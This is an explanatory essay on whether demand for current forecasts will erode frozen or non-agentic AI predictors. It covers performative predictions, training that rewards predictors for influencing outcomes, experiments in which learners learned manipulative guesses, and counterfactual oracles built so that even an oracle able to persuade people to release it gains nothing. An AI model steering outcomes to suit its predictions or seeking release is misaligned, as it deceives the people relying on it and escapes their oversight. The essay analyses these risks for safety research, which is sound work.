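# Whether demand for up-to-date predictions undermines frozen oracles and non-agentic predictors

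## What frozen predictors protect against, and the argument that demand will undo them

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI restricted to answering questions. A person reads its answers and decides what to do. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give typical uses such as helping a trader predict stock prices, a doctor make a diagnosis or a politician choose a policy. They consider it a safety advantage that an oracle neither acts directly on the world nor plans long-term.

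A non-agentic predictor is a more demanding version of the idea. Its developers train it to estimate what is true or what will happen without having a stake in which outcome occurs. A prominent current proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, the non-profit research organisation Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its guiding principle as separating understanding, however deep, from any preference about how the world unfolds.

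Some of these proposals also restrict when the system may learn. Training sets a system's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A frozen predictor's weights do not change after training, though it can still receive new inputs. This is a commercial drawback because customers want answers about the world as it is now, and a rival system that keeps learning from its results might give better ones. Whether that pressure would undo the safety benefit depends first on what the benefit is.

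### The path from an answer to the weights

Suppose a newspaper's AI service forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to leave their savings in the bank. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this example. If the service publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Publishing 30% makes the true probability roughly 25%, and publishing 75% makes it roughly 77%. For the same bank in the same condition, three different forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are each exactly right once readers have seen them.

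A performative prediction is a forecast whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem set forecasting social events apart from forecasting natural ones. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives two examples. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers move onto it.

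This kind of influence does not in itself worry safety researchers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers, and that the danger lies in how the oracle chooses between answers that would each prove right. A capable system could choose the one that leads to outcomes that suit it.

Training can reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a service publishes a prediction on Monday about whether a bank will suffer a run by Friday. Some readers respond by moving their savings, which partly determines the outcome. An automatic scorer then compares Monday's answer with Friday's outcome, and the training program changes the model's weights so that similar inputs will yield better-scoring answers in future. This change is an outcome gradient, meaning a weight change computed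 from the score of a published answer that could have affected the outcome.

The score doesn't depend on why the forecast was right. A 90% forecast that the bank will fail scores equally well whether the bank was already unsound or the forecast itself caused a run on a sound bank. On a standard accuracy score, forecasts of 10% and 90% also score better on average than 60%, because they leave less doubt about what will happen. Everitt and colleagues describe a trusted system that predicts a share will be worthless within a week. The company goes bankrupt as a result, and the system receives full reward. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts his own team's defeat and then throws the match.

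How strongly this pushes a predictor to influence outcomes depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, treats Friday's outcome as fixed. It moves the answer towards what happened without calculating how a different answer would have changed what depositors did. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures which hold the outcome fixed can settle on self-consistent answers, and that the one they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point. Selection among whole systems, by contrast, does take the effects of different answers into account. If the newspaper ran ten versions of the service for a year and kept the ones with the best records, those records would reflect each version's effect on the banks.

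Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the difference in a toy problem. A learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Learners trained by plain gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best-performing fifth. With this addition, learners could make the manipulative guess at high rates. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition led to earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The settings are small and artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often a real forecasting service would go wrong.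 But the results show that changing the training method can greatly change a learner's behaviour even when the measure of success stays the same.

Developers can cut the path in two places. They can cut it between the score and the weights by fixing the weights, so that Friday's score doesn't change next Monday's answer. They can also cut it between the answer and the outcome. If the newspaper trains its service only on bank runs that were over before the service existed, no forecast can improve its score by altering them. Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning has this structure, because the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers. After release, the system keeps answering as if its answers did not affect the outcome, whether or not they do.

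Fixed weights protect only if the system's training history is also clean. According to Everitt and colleagues, a frozen system still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. A bank-run service that learned from its own published forecasts for two years and was then frozen would keep whatever tendencies it had picked up in that time.

Freezing the weights also has limits. The newspaper's readers still react to the forecast. The forecast may be honestly wrong, or someone who wants to harm the bank may misuse it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves both dangers outside its safety argument for Scientist AI. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Steven Byrnes (2019) suggests that a sufficiently capable predictor might work out from general knowledge how people use systems like it, and let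 the effects of its answers influence its predictions without any direct experience of those effects. Byrnes labelled the post as brainstorming, and a commenter objected that gradient descent would discourage this behaviour because it begins with an inaccurate prediction.

### Three meanings of "up to date"

Customers who ask for current forecasts may want different things. The least demanding request is for a model with fixed weights to be given current information. The service takes in this morning's deposit figures, share price and news about a bank before it answers, much as a doctor who qualified ten years ago reads today's blood test. It applies the general relation between balance sheets, rumours and withdrawals, which is stored in the weights, to the bank's current position, which is given in the inputs. No score enters the process, so the path from scores to weights stays cut however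 often the inputs change.

A developer can also train new weights on new records. For example, the newspaper could add the past year's bank failures and survivals to its archive each January and train a fresh version. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this. In their design, observations made after release never enter the current training run, but they may join a larger dataset for a later one. Records of banks that the service never covered pose no problem, but records of banks it did cover contain outcomes that earlier forecasts helped produce, and repeatedly retraining on those could restore some of the feedback. The newspaper could leave those records out. It could also deliberately withhold some forecasts. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed erasure events, in which an answer is randomly selected to be hidden from everyone and sent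 to an automatic scorer.

Finally, the newspaper could train new weights on the scores of its published forecasts once the outcomes are known. This is the only one of these practices that necessarily uses outcome gradients. People also tend to picture it when they hear that a system "keeps learning", which may be why the case against frozen predictors can look stronger than its parts justify.

### The argument in five premises

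Nobody appears to have published that case whole. Its parts are scattered across papers and forum posts whose writers had other purposes, and the numbered version here is a reconstruction:

1. The safety benefit of a frozen or non-agentic predictor lasts only while the path from published answers to weights stays cut.
2. Fixed weights lose accuracy as the world changes.
3. Buyers pay for current answers.
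4. Training on the outcomes of published answers is the best way to restore accuracy.
5. Developers who refuse to train that way lose to those who do.

If all five hold, demand for up-to-date predictions will push developers into reopening the path, and the safety benefit will go with it.

Bengio and colleagues nearly state the first premise. They warn that using outcomes after release as a training signal would create pressure on the predictor to steer the world. They require consequence-invariant training, in which no signal may reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. This forbids even choosing between saved versions of a model by their error after release. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the premise, since not every learner manipulated when the path from outcomes back to training was open. Even so, a developer who keeps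 that path closed does not have to know in advance which training methods would exploit it, and this may be hard to know for systems much more capable than a toy learner.

It is well known in machine learning that models with fixed weights become less accurate over time. Paul Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, lists this first among the known problems of systems that developers train once and then deploy, because the problem changes and the training data become less relevant. Giving the model current inputs helps somewhat, but it does not fix concept drift, a change over time in the relation between what a predictor sees and what then happens. For example, once depositors can empty an account by phone in a minute, a rumour that used to produce a queue outside the branch may produce a run, and a model fitted to the old relation will misjudge even this morning's figures.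 The speed of the decline matters as much as the decline itself, because few customers would leave if accuracy took ten years to slip noticeably.

The premise about buyers gets the least argument, perhaps because it looks obvious. Heitzig gives one reason to accept it. Once people have read a forecast, a prediction that assumed nobody would read it describes the wrong world. But this is a reason to want forecasts that account for their own publication, not a reason to want newly updated weights. A predictor that never learns from live scores can still, in principle, estimate what will happen if the newspaper prints 60%, and Bengio and colleagues intend theirs to make such estimates. Buyers see the answers and not the training procedure, so they will pay for accuracy whether it comes from better inputs or from training on outcomes.

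The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the sources support less than one might expect. Christiano does say that the normal remedy for stale training data is to gather more while the system is in use and adjust the model periodically, or continuously if necessary. However, his preferred scheme trains on a random sample of cases. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates that scheme with an oracle that learns only from hidden answers. On Dai's account, the oracle keeps learning so that it can adjust to a changing world, but its output must have no causal influence on the labels. Christiano and Dai thus give two of the clearest statements of why an oracle should keep learning, but both pair them with a method that prevents its output from influencing its training data. The premise could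 still hold if this method's drawbacks are serious enough, but the need for fresh data does not establish it alone.

For some questions, the outcome after an answer is published is also a poor training signal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If the newspaper prints a 90% chance of a bank run and the central bank steps in to prevent it, the forecast has done its job but scores very badly. Training on that score would teach the service to stop giving warnings that work. Krueger and colleagues make a similar observation about collision alerts for drivers. Training on live scores could therefore make the product worse for customers who buy forecasts to prevent the events they predict.

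The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the competition argument most bluntly, predicting that Bengio's team "will always be behind" laboratories that let their AI explore. Its reason is that a system that can act and experiment will discover causes that a system learning passively from data cannot. Byrnes expected that developers would almost certainly place predictors in settings where their outputs shape their later inputs, because this is useful. His example was a system that names a promising solar-cell material and then receives a stack of journal articles about it. Both writers foresee pressure to loosen the restrictions on predictors, but neither argues that this pressure must lead to training on the scores of published answers, which the fifth premise requires.

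The argument also has to use "current" in the same sense throughout. Buyers very plausibly pay for forecasts that reflect this morning's news, but a model with fixed weights can supply those if it receives current inputs. The conclusion follows only if buyers would pay appreciably more for any further accuracy gained from live scores after the developer has updated the inputs and retrained on records that the forecasts did not affect. The size of that gain is an empirical question, and it probably varies a good deal between, say, bank runs and online advertising.

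### What it would mean for the design to erode

"Undermine" and "erode" are vague about what happens to a design. They could mean that developers abandon it, for example if the newspaper replaces its frozen service with one that learns from every forecast it prints. An outside observer could find this out fairly easily from product announcements and technical documentation.

They might instead drop the restriction without changing the name. Suppose the newspaper still advertises a non-agentic forecaster, but an engineer has started to choose each month's model by how accurate last month's published forecasts were. Customers would not notice the change, though they might notice better forecasts. The model still receives no live gradient updates, but the outcomes of published answers now determine which weights stay in service. Krueger and colleagues describe off-line training as a common but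 potentially brittle way to keep such incentives from taking effect, since practitioners who do not understand what it was preventing may undo it with a change that looks innocuous.

Or frozen predictors might survive only in niches. A bank regulator may care more that a predictor was never rewarded for influencing depositors than about the last few points of accuracy, while newspapers and traders buy forecasts from predictors that are continually updated. How much safety would be lost depends on the niche. Bengio and colleagues propose that their predictor could also serve as a guardrail, which estimates the harm an AI agent's intended action would do before the agent is allowed to carry it out. In that role, a predictor could prevent a lot of damage even with a tiny share of the market. But a frozen bank-run forecaster that only the regulator consults would not stop the newspaper's forecasts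 from influencing depositors.

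## How much accuracy a frozen predictor loses over time

Researchers can test whether a model with fixed weights loses accuracy by scoring it on progressively later events. Scores usually fall, for several reasons. A language model does well on questions about 2021 partly because its training data described 2021, and it loses that advantage for events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when those data end. It may also lack recent news, which a developer can add to the prompt. New weights are needed only when the cause is concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes.

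### The Daily Oracle benchmark

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced a benchmark called Daily Oracle. They used language models to turn daily news articles into questions written as if the reported event had not happened yet, such as which New York Mets player will go on the injured list before a certain game. They tested eight models on about 31,500 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about what guessing would achieve. On four-option multiple-choice questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

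These models are now old, and the averages mix recall with forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, scored 81% on true/false questions about 2020 and 64% on those about 2024, most of which required forecasting rather than recall. Refusals also lowered some scores because the researchers counted them as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B often refused to answer and scored 36% on the true/false questions for 2024, well below chance.

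GPT-3.5 gives a cleaner measure of the loss because its training data stopped in September 2021, before any of the years compared here. Its true/false accuracy fell from 59.4% in 2022 to 57.1% in 2023 and 56.1% in 2024. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 44.4% to 41.5%, then rose to 43.1%. The two-year losses were 3.3 and 1.3 percentage points, much smaller than the headline figures.

Dai and colleagues also gave models five news articles per question, all published before the day of the event. This raised accuracy for some models, but the downward trend remained. They then supplied the article that contained the answer, so the task tested reading comprehension rather than forecasting. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on newer articles. The researchers concluded that the models' weights were out of date and that models need continued training. This result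 is their best evidence of concept drift, though a model that had already stored the answer would also have had some advantage on older articles.

### Newer models

Later experiments show how much of the drop in accuracy at a model's training cutoff can come from answers it had already seen in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on forecasting questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data stop in September 2024 and DeepSeek's around the end of that year. The paper used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek lost its lead and scored 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21. *WorldReasoner*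 (2026) removed questions about events that had begun before GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the model's accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 52.7%. A newspaper that forecasts next Friday's bank runs never has this advantage, because no training data include the outcome.

Where models have few stored answers, the cutoff matters much less. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, without access to news, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Scores before and after the cutoff differed by only about 0.03, and the later ones were better. The comparison is clean only for Claude Opus 4.1, because the other three models had training data from after the end of June 2025, when the "after" period began. Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.211 to 0.183 (lower is better), presumably because the later questions were easier. Opus 4.6, with five more months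 of training data, did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the later questions. But the paper did not separate questions by time since the cutoff, so it could have missed a slow decline.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found modest losses in accuracy on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. Asked which of four technical approaches would succeed, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time on advances after its cutoff, 3.8 points lower than on earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.3 points. Asked whether an advance would happen at all, both models scored close to 50% before and after the cutoff, which is near chance and left little room for a decline.

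Current documents help newer models too, but not on every question. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), retrieval corrected 41 forecasts, in some cases by supplying evidence such as a central bank's split vote, but it misled the models on 11 questions. On another 76, about a quarter of the benchmark, the models did worse than a constant 50% forecast with or without retrieval. Old weights don't explain some of these failures. When every published box-office forecast overestimated a film's opening, for example, the models retrieved the same mistake. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that models with five retrieved articles per question became gradually less accurate from May to August 2025. The questions changed over those months, so the decline doesn't show whether the models had become outdated or the questions had become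 harder.

A better test compares models with different weights on the same questions. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on web text from single years and tested each on text from the other years. Compared with a model trained on the test year, each model's extra error grew smoothly with the gap in years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. This is good evidence that a frozen model loses accuracy over time, although predicting the next word on a web page is quite different from predicting an event such as a bank run.

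The experiment closest to the newspaper's situation comes from finance. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took numerical forecasting models that other researchers had trained, with a separate version for data up to the end of each year. They used different versions to make the same forecast from the same history of market returns. For the US market, weights that were one year newer reduced the error by only 0.72 percentage points, measured against the error of a forecast that repeats the historical average. Moving to the next year's version, whose training data ran past the forecast date, increased the error by 5.65 points. Newer weights were not reliably better when the inputs were equally current. However, stock returns are hard to predict, and in a field with more stable patterns, fresh weights might help more or be needed less often.

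### Hospital risk scores

Medicine has longer records, and some show large losses of accuracy. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Since the formula had not changed, the higher prediction means that patients had more risk factors, yet fewer of them died. Current patient data made the forecast worse in this case, because the formula still used an outdated death rate for any given set of risk factors.

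The same article describes models to predict kidney injury that researchers built from US veterans' hospital records for 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well over time, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

A developer can sometimes restore a model's lost accuracy without rebuilding it. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a Polish intensive-care registry for 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but each factor's relative importance stays the same, so re-estimating one baseline number is enough. In structural drift, the factors' importance changes too, and the developer has to re-estimate the whole model. Many of the associations between factors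 and mortality in the registry changed over the decade, but the changes partly offset one another, and the fitted model showed only level drift.

Even this small repair may use outcomes the model helped produce. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using T-MACS, a tool for diagnosing heart attacks, changes how patients' measurements relate to their outcomes. If doctors treat high-scoring patients more aggressively and more of them survive, a baseline fitted to those survivals is a small-scale outcome gradient. Developers could avoid this by using records from hospitals that don't use the tool.

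### How an average hides the loss

A frozen model need not get worse at applying knowledge that doesn't change, such as the laws of physics. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 1,643 reasoning problems generated from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on papers published after the models' training cutoffs. But when they blanked out words in the same papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. The results differed depending on whether the task tested reasoning or memory of the text.

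Base rates (how often something happens in general) tend to go out of date slowly. The kidney-injury rate moved by 1.5 percentage points in nine years, so the 2003 figure would still have been a usable starting point in 2012. Information about the state of a market goes out of date much faster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that, as an event's resolution approached, prediction-market prices reflected breaking news more quickly than language models' forecasts did and soon became more accurate. Only fresher inputs can close a gap of hours, because annual retraining is too infrequent.

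Suppose 90% of the questions put to a predictor concern things that have not changed, and its accuracy on them stays at 90%. On the other 10%, its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. Its overall accuracy then falls only to 85%, which may be tolerable unless a customer's questions are about the things that changed. A forecaster of bank runs could look accurate for years because most banks have no run in most weeks, and then miss the first run in which depositors withdraw their money by phone.

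Opposite trends can also cancel out in an average. When Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on dated material, accuracy fell over the years on a scientific citation prediction task but rose on questions about news. The effect of updating the weights also varies by subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found in *TiC-LM* that mixing old text into the new training data could hurt performance on fast-changing subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch, but helped with stable ones like mathematics.

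### The safety cost of old weights

Outdated predictions are usually an inconvenience, but they can let an AI agent do harm when the predictor serves as its guardrail. Suppose a bank uses a frozen predictor to approve its agent's actions, and the agent tries to connect customers' accounts to a payment service that appeared after the predictor's cutoff. Criminals have found a way to empty accounts through that service. The predictor's training data doesn't include the attack, but it does include hundreds of harmless requests that resemble this one, so the predictor may confidently approve the connection.

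*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in programming by testing models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Accuracy stayed nearly flat across versions for functions that had never changed, but fell towards the newest versions for functions that had. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 to 10 points on the changed functions. Putting the right documentation in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, while stating only the version number made no measurable difference. According to the paper, a model often falls back on a familiar function that still runs, so nothing prompts it to look up the documentation. A guardrail with a search tool could likewise miss a new danger because nothing prompts it to search.

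Old weights can also cause false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check academic citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-alarm rate of nearly 60% on recent papers. More recent training data did not reliably solve the problem, and one model with data up to June 2025 was still among the worst. False alarms are safer than missed attacks, but people tend to switch off a guardrail that blocks too much legitimate work.

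The drift in hospital scores matters here because a guardrail typically compares a probability with a limit, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, but still gives 0.5% to a type of action that now causes such harm 2% of the time. It will approve every action of that type, even if it correctly ranks them as riskier than most. EuroSCORE happened to overestimate risk, but a security predictor may well come to underestimate it, because attackers look for methods that existing defences don't recognise.

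Freezing therefore isn't safe by default, because it leaves a predictor less able to recognise new dangers.

### Whether predictors notice that they are out of date

Defenders of frozen predictors can reply that a well-calibrated one would become less certain as its knowledge aged, or decline to answer. A guardrail could then block the action or pass it to a person. Outdated knowledge would then cause inconvenience rather than a safety problem, provided the predictor can detect when it is out of date.

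Models do sometimes respond to missing information. In the Daily Oracle tests, Mixtral-8x7B refused 14–28% of questions when it had no documents and 3–15% when it had retrieved articles. Li and colleagues found in their Polymarket experiment that the Claude models converged on similar, hedged probabilities after the cutoff. But the wording of a question about a future event shows that the answer is uncertain, which is not true of a question about a rule or tool that has quietly changed.

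Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested this harder case with questions about who holds positions such as head of government or football coach. Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, years after he had left. The researchers checked whether standard measures of a model's uncertainty could distinguish facts that had changed since training from facts that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these measures scored between 0.49 and 0.57 across six open models, while a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations scored between 0.83 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained usable signs of outdated knowledge that the models' expressed confidence did not reflect. The models were fairly small, with training cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and the classifier needs examples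 of facts that have changed. Developers could collect these examples from public records that the predictor's answers never influenced.

Asking a model what it knows is less dependable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about dated US facts, such as inflation rates and share prices, and had them mark each answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 was too cautious. In a controlled subset, it answered 76% of questions correctly but marked only 38% of its answers as known. Llama-3.3-70B was overconfident, which is more dangerous. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but it still marked answers as known for facts dated up to early 2023.

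An operator could set the guardrail to treat everything after its official cutoff as unfamiliar. But Llama-3.3-70B's official cutoff is December 2023, more than two years after it stopped being accurate on these facts. *LLMLagBench* (2025) likewise reports gaps of months to years between stated and measured cutoffs. The gap matters because developers and researchers already use models well past their cutoffs. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), for example, tested five leading models on events at least 19 months after their cutoffs.

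Regular testing on recent cases is a better safeguard. Across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, Thomas and colleagues found that predicting a model's score for the next year from its score on the latest year gave about a third less error than using its average over all earlier years. The operator of a frozen guardrail should draw these cases from places where the guardrail was not in use, so that choosing a replacement based on the results does not reward models for influencing outcomes.

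## Oracles that learn only from unread answers

An operator can also get clean recent cases where the predictor is in use by occasionally keeping an answer secret. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their counterfactual oracle around this idea. It earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it can learn from this week's events without gaining anything by influencing them.

### How the reward works

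Suppose the newspaper asks its oracle for the probability that a bank will suffer a run by Friday. Once the oracle has answered, a random draw decides whether the newspaper publishes the answer. Usually it does, and the oracle receives no reward, however accurate the answer was. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, written E, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic scorer stores it until Friday, then compares it with what happened to the bank.

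The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it predicts, here 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. I_E is 1 after an erasure event and 0 otherwise, so the reward is zero for every published answer. S is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true expected value. One common rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

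With this rule, the average score for an unread answer is −V − (m − o)², where m and V are the average and variance of F when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change m or V, so the oracle's best answer is o = m. Armstrong and O'Rorke write this as o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure event.

A published answer could change both quantities by influencing depositors, but I_E is 0 when an answer is published, so neither change earns the oracle any reward. Everitt and colleagues show this in a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, and the diagram has no causal path to that copy from the answer people read.

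Armstrong and O'Rorke make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message would persuade people to release it. The oracle still gains nothing by sending that message. If people read it, the operator has already shut the oracle down with zero reward, and if the draw erases the message, nobody sees it. The argument requires a scorer that the oracle can't tamper with and an oracle that pursues reward only on the current question.

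The scorer must also be able to grade the answer without a person judging it, which limits what people can ask. An oracle will give useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure event. In *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong describes a way to ask which research team deserves funding. The funders commit to choosing two teams at random whenever they don't see the answer, paying both for a year and comparing the results. After an erasure event, people may therefore have to pay for an expensive trial as well as go without the answer.

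### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees a forecast, the companies earn profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the oracle's forecast for a company is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of the profit without a visible forecast plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erased answers.

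Training reduced the oracle's error to zero on unread answers but not on published ones. If a company would earn 10 when nobody reads the forecast, the trained oracle predicts 10. When the forecast is published, readers react and the company earns 7 + 6 = 13. Every published forecast for a profitable company is too low by the same proportion. If each company comes up equally often, the root-mean-square error of published forecasts is about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when forecasts go unread.

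More training can't remove this error, because the oracle already predicts correctly what it is rewarded for predicting. The newspaper couldn't fix the error by printing 13 instead, because the company would then earn 14.8. Only a forecast of 17.5 would come true once published, and retraining on the profits that follow published forecasts would push the forecasts towards that figure.

The network was much too simple to plan any manipulation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system that could. It does show that a learner trained only on erased answers can learn to predict accurately what happens when no one reads its answer, and how much those outcomes can differ from what happens when the answer is published.

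### An oracle that was never frozen

The oracle in this design keeps updating its weights for as long as people use it, provided that some of its answers stay unread. The argument that demand for current answers will force developers to abandon frozen oracles therefore doesn't apply to this design, one of the best-known oracle proposals.

Paul Christiano's remedy for stale training data, which is to train on a random sample of live cases, works in much the same way. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he proposes choosing training cases only after the system has handled them. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't treat them differently from the rest, so good behaviour on them should carry over to the others. A dataset collected before release can't offer this guarantee, because later cases may differ. Christiano thought the full scheme would be excessive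 for most purposes, and that developers would usually find something less demanding.

Wei Dai also considers online learning (training that continues during use) an essential feature of a counterfactual oracle. The people who produce the correct label may see the question but not the oracle's answer. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly harmfully, while it adjusts to a change. Continual learning shortens the time a predictor is out of date but doesn't eliminate it.

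A developer who wants fresher weights can therefore have them at a price, which is the share of answers that customers don't get.

### How many answers a developer must withhold

Suppose a service answers 10,000 different questions a day and withholds 1% of the answers, leaving 100 unread answers a day to learn from. If the events it predicts happen about 20% of the time, the typical error in estimating that rate from n cases is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). That is 4 percentage points after one day, with 100 cases, and about 1.5 points after a week, with 700.

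| Share withheld | Unread answers per day | Error after one day | Error after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 13 points | 4.8 points |
| 1% | 100 | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

If the rate jumped overnight from 20% to 30%, a service that withheld 1% of its answers would probably see signs of the change within a day or two. At 0.1%, it would need ten days to collect as much evidence as it would get in one day at 1%. Halving the error requires four times as many unread answers, so the last few points of accuracy take many more answers than the first few.

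These figures are for a single rate, so they fit what the Polish intensive-care study called level drift, where one baseline number has moved and the rest of the model still works. If the importance of individual risk factors has changed too, the same 100 cases have to support many estimates. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A hundred banks caught in the same panic provide much less information than a hundred with unrelated troubles.

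Rare events are even harder to learn to predict. If one question in a thousand concerns a bank that will suffer a run, 100 unread answers a day will include a run about once every ten days. The service would quickly learn that most banks are safe, but it would take longer to learn what the banks that suffer runs have in common. It could start from a model trained on historical runs and use the unread answers only for corrections, but it would still need time to learn about a new kind of run.

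Withholding more answers doesn't make the labels for slow outcomes arrive sooner. If a question asks what will happen within three months, its label arrives three months later, whether the service withholds 0.1% of its answers or all of them. A competitor that trains on published answers faces the same delay, so for long-range forecasts it gets more data but doesn't get it any sooner.

Rubi and Johannes object in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this way of training can be slow and expensive and gives up opportunities to learn. All three objections are fair, but the table suggests that how much they matter depends heavily on the number of questions. A service with 10,000 questions a day can correct a common rate quickly by withholding one answer in a hundred. A service with 50 questions a day that withheld the same share would wait two days, on average, for a single unread answer.

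### Holdout sets in medicine

Medical statisticians have studied the drawbacks of learning only from unread predictions more carefully, because doctors' responses to hospital risk scores make high-risk patients look safer in later records. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients, called a holdout set. Doctors treat these patients without a score, and the developers fit the next version of the model to data from this group alone.

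The holdout set has to be random. It can't consist of patients who received a score but no treatment, since their doctors may have had reasons for not treating them that the records don't show. For the same reason, the newspaper couldn't replace withheld forecasts with ones that happened to attract few readers.

If a health service sees N patients and holds out n of them, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

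The first term is the total harm to the n patients without a score, averaging k₁ each. The second is the total harm to everyone else, whose score comes from a model trained on those n patients. Their average harm, k₂(n), falls as n grows, but each additional patient improves the score by less than the one before. The best n is reached when withholding the score from one more patient harms that patient as much as it helps all the others combined.

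Suppose that k₂(n) = c + a/n for constants a and c, where a/n is the avoidable part. The cost is then lowest at n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)), so the best holdout set grows only with the square root of the population. With four times as many patients, the holdout set doubles in size and the share of patients who go without a score halves. If forecasting services follow the same rule, large ones can withhold a smaller share of their answers than small ones.

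The formula also implies that more frequent updates leave more patients without a score. Refitting four times as often leaves a quarter as many patients between updates. Each update then needs half as large a holdout set, but there are four times as many updates, so the total number of patients without a score doubles. This assumes that each version learns only from its own holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that combining data from successive updates could reduce the total.

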